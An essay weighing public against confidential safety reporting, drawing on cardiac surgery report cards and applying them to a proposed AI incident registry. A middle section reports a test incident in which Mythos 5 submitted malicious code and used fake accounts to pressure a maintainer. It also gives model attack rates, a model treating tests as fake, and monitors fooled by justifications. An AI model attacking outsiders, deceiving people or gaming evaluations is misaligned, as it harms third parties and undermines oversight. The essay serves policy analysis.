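Keeping safety records private requires legal protection and considerable effort, and it isn't clear that privacy makes anyone safer. Hospitals have tried both approaches in heart care. New York has published death rates for named hospitals and surgeons since the early 1990s, while Michigan's hospitals shared theirs in confidence. Publication seems to have pushed some poor performers to improve or stop operating, but it also gave doctors a reason to avoid the patients most likely to die.

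### New York's report cards

New York's health department began collecting data on heart operations in 1989, and in December 1990 it published each hospital's risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery. It had not planned to name surgeons, but the newspaper *Newsday* sued for their results and won.

Hannan, Kilburn and colleagues (1994) reported in *Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* that the death rate among bypass patients fell 21% between 1989 and 1992, from 3.52% to 2.78%. After risk adjustment, it fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. The adjusted drop is larger because, according to the hospitals' records, patients were much sicker by 1992. Some of them surely were, but Green and Wintfeld (1995) pointed out in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* that the share of patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in about two years.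 That rise is too fast to reflect worsening health alone, so hospitals were probably recording illnesses that they had previously left out.

The cause of the raw drop is also disputed. Massachusetts, which published nothing, improved about as much as New York. But *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found that deaths among Medicare's bypass patients fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. That favours New York's programme, although more than half of the period came before the first report. The state also introduced the registry and publication at almost the same time, so these figures can't separate their effects.

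### Patients whom surgeons turned away

A surgeon who expects his death rate to be published can lower it by refusing the sickest patients. Risk adjustment is meant to remove this incentive, but it may not work on surgeons who don't trust the adjustment. In a survey of New York cardiologists, 79% agreed that publication had influenced their decisions about whether to treat critically ill patients (Narins, Dozier and colleagues, 2005, *The Influence of Public Reporting of Outcome Data on Medical Decision Making by Physicians*).

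If surgeons turn sick patients away, the death rate after surgery falls even if more people die, because it excludes patients who never have the operation. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) avoided this problem in *Is More Information Better?* by following elderly heart attack patients whether or not they had surgery. They compared New York and Pennsylvania, which published surgeons' results, with states that did not. After publication began, the mix of patients having bypass surgery in the two states became healthier relative to other states. Surgeons did more operations, mostly on people who were less ill. Sicker patients more often went to teaching hospitals, which probably helped some of them. Overall, though, costs rose and sicker patients did worse.

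This is the best evidence that publication did harm, but it covers only the first few years and relies on insurance records to judge how ill patients were. Peterson and colleagues found no such loss of access. Elderly New Yorkers became more likely to have a bypass after a heart attack, and the share of bypass patients who left the state for the operation fell slightly. Both findings could be right if surgeons refused some very sick patients while operating on more patients overall.

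### New York and Michigan

*Public Reporting and Case Selection for Percutaneous Coronary Interventions* (Moscucci, Eagle and colleagues, 2005) compared New York's public system with the confidential one run by a Michigan collaborative. It covered 69,048 angioplasty cases from New York and 11,374 from eight hospitals in the Michigan collaborative. In angioplasty, a cardiologist opens a blocked heart artery from the inside.

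| | New York (published) | Michigan (confidential) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died in hospital | 0.83% | 1.54% |
| Patients treated for a heart attack | 8.7% | 14.4% |
| Patients in cardiogenic shock | 0.38% | 2.56% |

Michigan's raw death rate was almost twice New York's, but the two states' rates were indistinguishable after risk adjustment. Patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts are failing to pump enough blood, often die whatever treatment they receive, and they made up nearly seven times as large a share of Michigan's cases.

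New York's cardiologists may have been avoiding patients in shock. The two registries may also have applied the definition of shock differently, or the eight Michigan hospitals may have attracted unusually sick people. The authors were not neutral either, since one of them, David Share, had proposed the Michigan collaborative. *Association of Public Reporting for Percutaneous Coronary Intervention* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012), a later study, avoids some of these problems by starting from all heart attack patients. In three states that published results, 37.7% of Medicare's heart attack patients had angioplasty, compared with 42.7% in seven states that didn't. Deaths did not clearly differ, so some of the procedures that doctors avoided may not have helped.

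From 2006, New York left patients in the most severe shock out of its published figures. McCabe, Waldo and colleagues (2016) report in *Treatment and Outcomes of Acute Myocardial Infarction Complicated by Shock* that angioplasty for patients in shock then increased faster in New York than in comparison states, and that these patients' death rate also fell faster. This suggests that the earlier avoidance was real and harmful, and that a fairly small change to what the state published could reduce it.

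### Publishing by choice

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons combines confidential reporting with voluntary publication. Its members had sent it their results confidentially for 20 years before it began, in 2010, to let them publish star ratings calculated from the same registry. Shahian, Grover and colleagues (2015) report in *The Society of Thoracic Surgeons Voluntary Public Reporting Initiative* that the share of programmes publishing their bypass ratings rose from 22% to 46% in about four years. They found no sign that those programmes had started avoiding high-risk patients. Most programmes get two stars, so one more death rarely changes a rating, which may reduce the incentive to avoid such patients.

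The programmes that published had better results than those that didn't, probably because programmes with poor ratings kept them private, though publication may also have helped. When a fifth of programmes publish, nobody can conclude much from a hospital's decision not to, but if all but one or two of six AI developers published, the remaining ones would be conspicuous.

### What secrecy shelters and what publication prompts

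The best argument for confidentiality is that people who feel safe will reveal things that no rule could force them to reveal. The visitors who found the gap in Dartmouth's care after surgery might have been more guarded if they had expected a journalist to read their notes. Michigan's hospitals probably would not have joined without a promise of anonymity.

The children's heart surgery unit in Bristol, England, shows how badly secrecy can fail. The hospital sent its results to a national register that kept units anonymous. *Learning from Bristol* (2001), the report of a public inquiry, concluded that 30 to 35 more children under one died there from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical unit. People had enough data to raise questions from the late 1980s, but parents could not see the figures, and the bodies that might have acted were unsure whose job it was.

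Publication makes such figures harder to ignore. St Peter's Hospital in Albany had a poor rating in New York's reports, and its surgeons describe their response in *How a New York Cardiac Surgery Program Uses Outcomes Data* (Dziuban, McIlduff and colleagues, 1994). They found the problem in emergency operations, after which 11 of 42 patients had died in 1992. They began stabilising these patients before surgery, and in 1993 none of 54 died. The public rating gave the surgeons a reason to investigate, although they could have found the same problem using private data.

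Patients mostly didn't respond to New York State's report cards on bypass surgery. *The Predictive Accuracy of the New York State Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery Report-Card System* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found that ratings barely changed hospitals' share of operations. However, about one in five surgeons in the worst-rated quarter stopped doing bypass surgery in the state within two years, a much higher proportion than among the best-rated surgeons.

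Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003) came closest to a direct test in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* An employers' group in Wisconsin published the results of 24 hospitals, and the researchers randomly assigned other hospitals to get a private report or none. The hospitals in the public report did more to improve the areas where they had scored badly. The 24 weren't chosen at random, so they may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the experience at St Peter's.

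### Testing less, or testing gently

An AI developer can lower its published incident count by running fewer tests or easier ones. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of demanding runs and 0.5% of easy ones. A developer that does 100 of each should expect about 20 incidents. If it does 200 easy runs instead, it should expect one. Its published count would fall by about 95%, with no change to the model or the total number of runs.

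Avoiding a hard test could do more damage than refusing a patient, who may at least find another hospital, because the danger stays in a product that millions of people use. The developer may not be acting in bad faith, since a manager who has just read a hostile headline might sincerely decide that the test behind it was unrealistic.

New York's experience suggests leaving the hardest tests out of any published rate, but still requiring developers to run them and share the results in confidence. Dranove and colleagues could detect the avoidance because they counted people the surgeons had not selected. The same method could be applied to AI by having an outside tester choose the tasks, or by checking a log of every run the developer started.

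### What outsiders learned from one public account

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 attempts at a hacking exercise with seven models, with open internet access and some safeguards switched off. In ten attempts, a model took action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. A less demanding test would probably have found nothing.

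AISI told the code-hosting site GitHub about the incident, then published a first account a week after its security team raised the alarm. The account included the total number of attempts, which most AI incident reports omit. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs involved in the incident, out of 43 attempts according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other, out of 35 attempts. These figures should be interpreted with care because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

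The institute also described its own mistakes. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But models also misbehaved in runs with adequate instructions, so fixing the instructions would not have been enough. Other testers could check their own set-ups for these mistakes without joining a registry.

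A full investigation followed on 23 October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. They counted how often each model tried to deliver an attack on somebody outside the exercise, and read the models' written reasoning to see why they held back in the other cases.

| Model | Attempted to deliver an attack | Main reason given for holding back |
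|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A public table containing only scores would rank GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 as equally safe. GPT-5.5's written reasoning suggests that it might attack if attacking were easier, although written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that the results it was seeing were fake.

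Other developers can use several of the findings directly. Mythos 5 often went ahead with an attack in situations where it answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. Most of the other models did the same at least sometimes. So a developer that tests a model by asking whether an action is acceptable may learn little about whether the model would take it. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn that a monitor can miss an attack if it accepts the model's justification, and Mythos 5 often gave bad justifications for treating real people as simulated.

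Publication also let readers compare two explanations of the same behaviour. The institute's researchers suspect that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards whatever would let it finish the task. Anthropic's researchers suggest a kind of "momentum", in which the model treats its own earlier actions and notes as a sign that somebody has approved its course (quoted in Deutscher, *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, 2026). Both may be right, but the second gives more reason to change how agents keep notes. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations also disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. If Anthropic alone had filed a report, other developers might have heard only its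 side.

Outsiders still had to take much on trust. A few researchers at the institute and Anthropic could read the complete transcripts, a larger group saw edited versions, and the public got short excerpts. The institute was also giving the records to METR for an independent review. The case is weak evidence that developers would publish as freely about themselves, because a government body that sells no models has less to lose from candour than a company does.

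### Who sees what, and when

One way to combine confidentiality and publication is to keep a report confidential at first and publish it by a fixed date. Software researchers often do this with security flaws, commonly giving the maker 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly. The delay protects people during the repair, and the deadline prevents the company from keeping the flaw secret indefinitely. The institute's two-step account roughly followed this pattern and would have met the draft SAFE exchange's 30-day deadline for a preliminary public report.

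The drawback of publishing reports after three months is that engineers will word them carefully from the start. The registry could reduce this problem by publishing only facts, such as what the model did, under what conditions, and what the company has fixed, while keeping the engineers' discussion of causes confidential. Reports of near misses that affected nobody outside the company could remain entirely confidential.

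Publishing totals but keeping the details private would protect candour better. If six developers published only a combined figure of 60 incidents, a company that cut its count from ten to five by testing less rigorously would lower the total by just 8%, so it would gain little. But it would also feel little pressure to improve, and a developer with a record as bad as Bristol's could go unnoticed. Publishing each company's total would restore both the pressure to improve and the temptation to test less rigorously. Any total would also need to be published with figures on monitoring.

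A third design would give access only to regulators. This suits details that could help an attacker, and it lets officials compare companies without ranking them publicly. However, companies would be reporting to the people who can punish them, and the public could not tell whether officials had read the reports. In Bristol, several official bodies could have acted and none did. Arnold and Llerena add that many of the best questions about the Hugging Face breach came from people outside government, including employees of OpenAI and its competitors. They also note that a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet, which is a reason to require every company to publish some information.

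Private review by an independent body can provide some of the safety benefits of publication. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company missed the January breach in its first search, and that staff came across the missing records while assembling material for METR. Preparing for an outside reader was enough to reveal what the search had missed. Under the agreement for that investigation, Anthropic lets its employees share confidential information with METR.

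The reviewer should publish the terms of such a review so that readers can judge how much weight to give it. In a separate piece of work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that they saw only the company's report and that Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing.

The case for a publication deadline looks strongest for incidents that affect someone outside the company, since the victims may speak anyway and other testers can use the facts. Incident rates that name the developer are the riskiest to publish while developers still choose their own tests, because they most resemble New York's death rates.

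### Evidence that could settle it

Whether confidentiality or publication does more for safety depends largely on how much less candidly members would report incidents if the reports were published, which a registry could measure. Auditors could plant 100 staged incidents in members' logs before a publication rule took effect and 100 more afterwards, then count how many were reported to the coordinating centre each time. If the number fell from 90 to 60, the rule would have cut reporting by a third, and it would look better to publish only totals or to give only regulators access to the reports. If the number hardly changed, the argument for keeping incidents secret would be much weaker.

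To check whether publication leads developers to use easier tests, the centre could run the same reference model through each developer's tests every few months. If the model misbehaved less often after publication started, the tests would have become easier.

The centre could measure what publication adds by randomising its timing. *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009) describes a similar trial in Ontario, which randomly assigned 86 hospital organisations to have their results published in early 2004 or about 20 months later. Early publication did not clearly improve the overall measures of care. The death rate after heart attacks was 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group, but this difference was barely statistically significant.

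With so few developers, the centre would have to randomise reports instead of companies, publishing some after 30 days and others after 180. It could then see whether early publication led outsiders to find and repair the same fault sooner than a private warning did. This wouldn't measure the loss of candour, because any company filing a report would know that the report might be published early.
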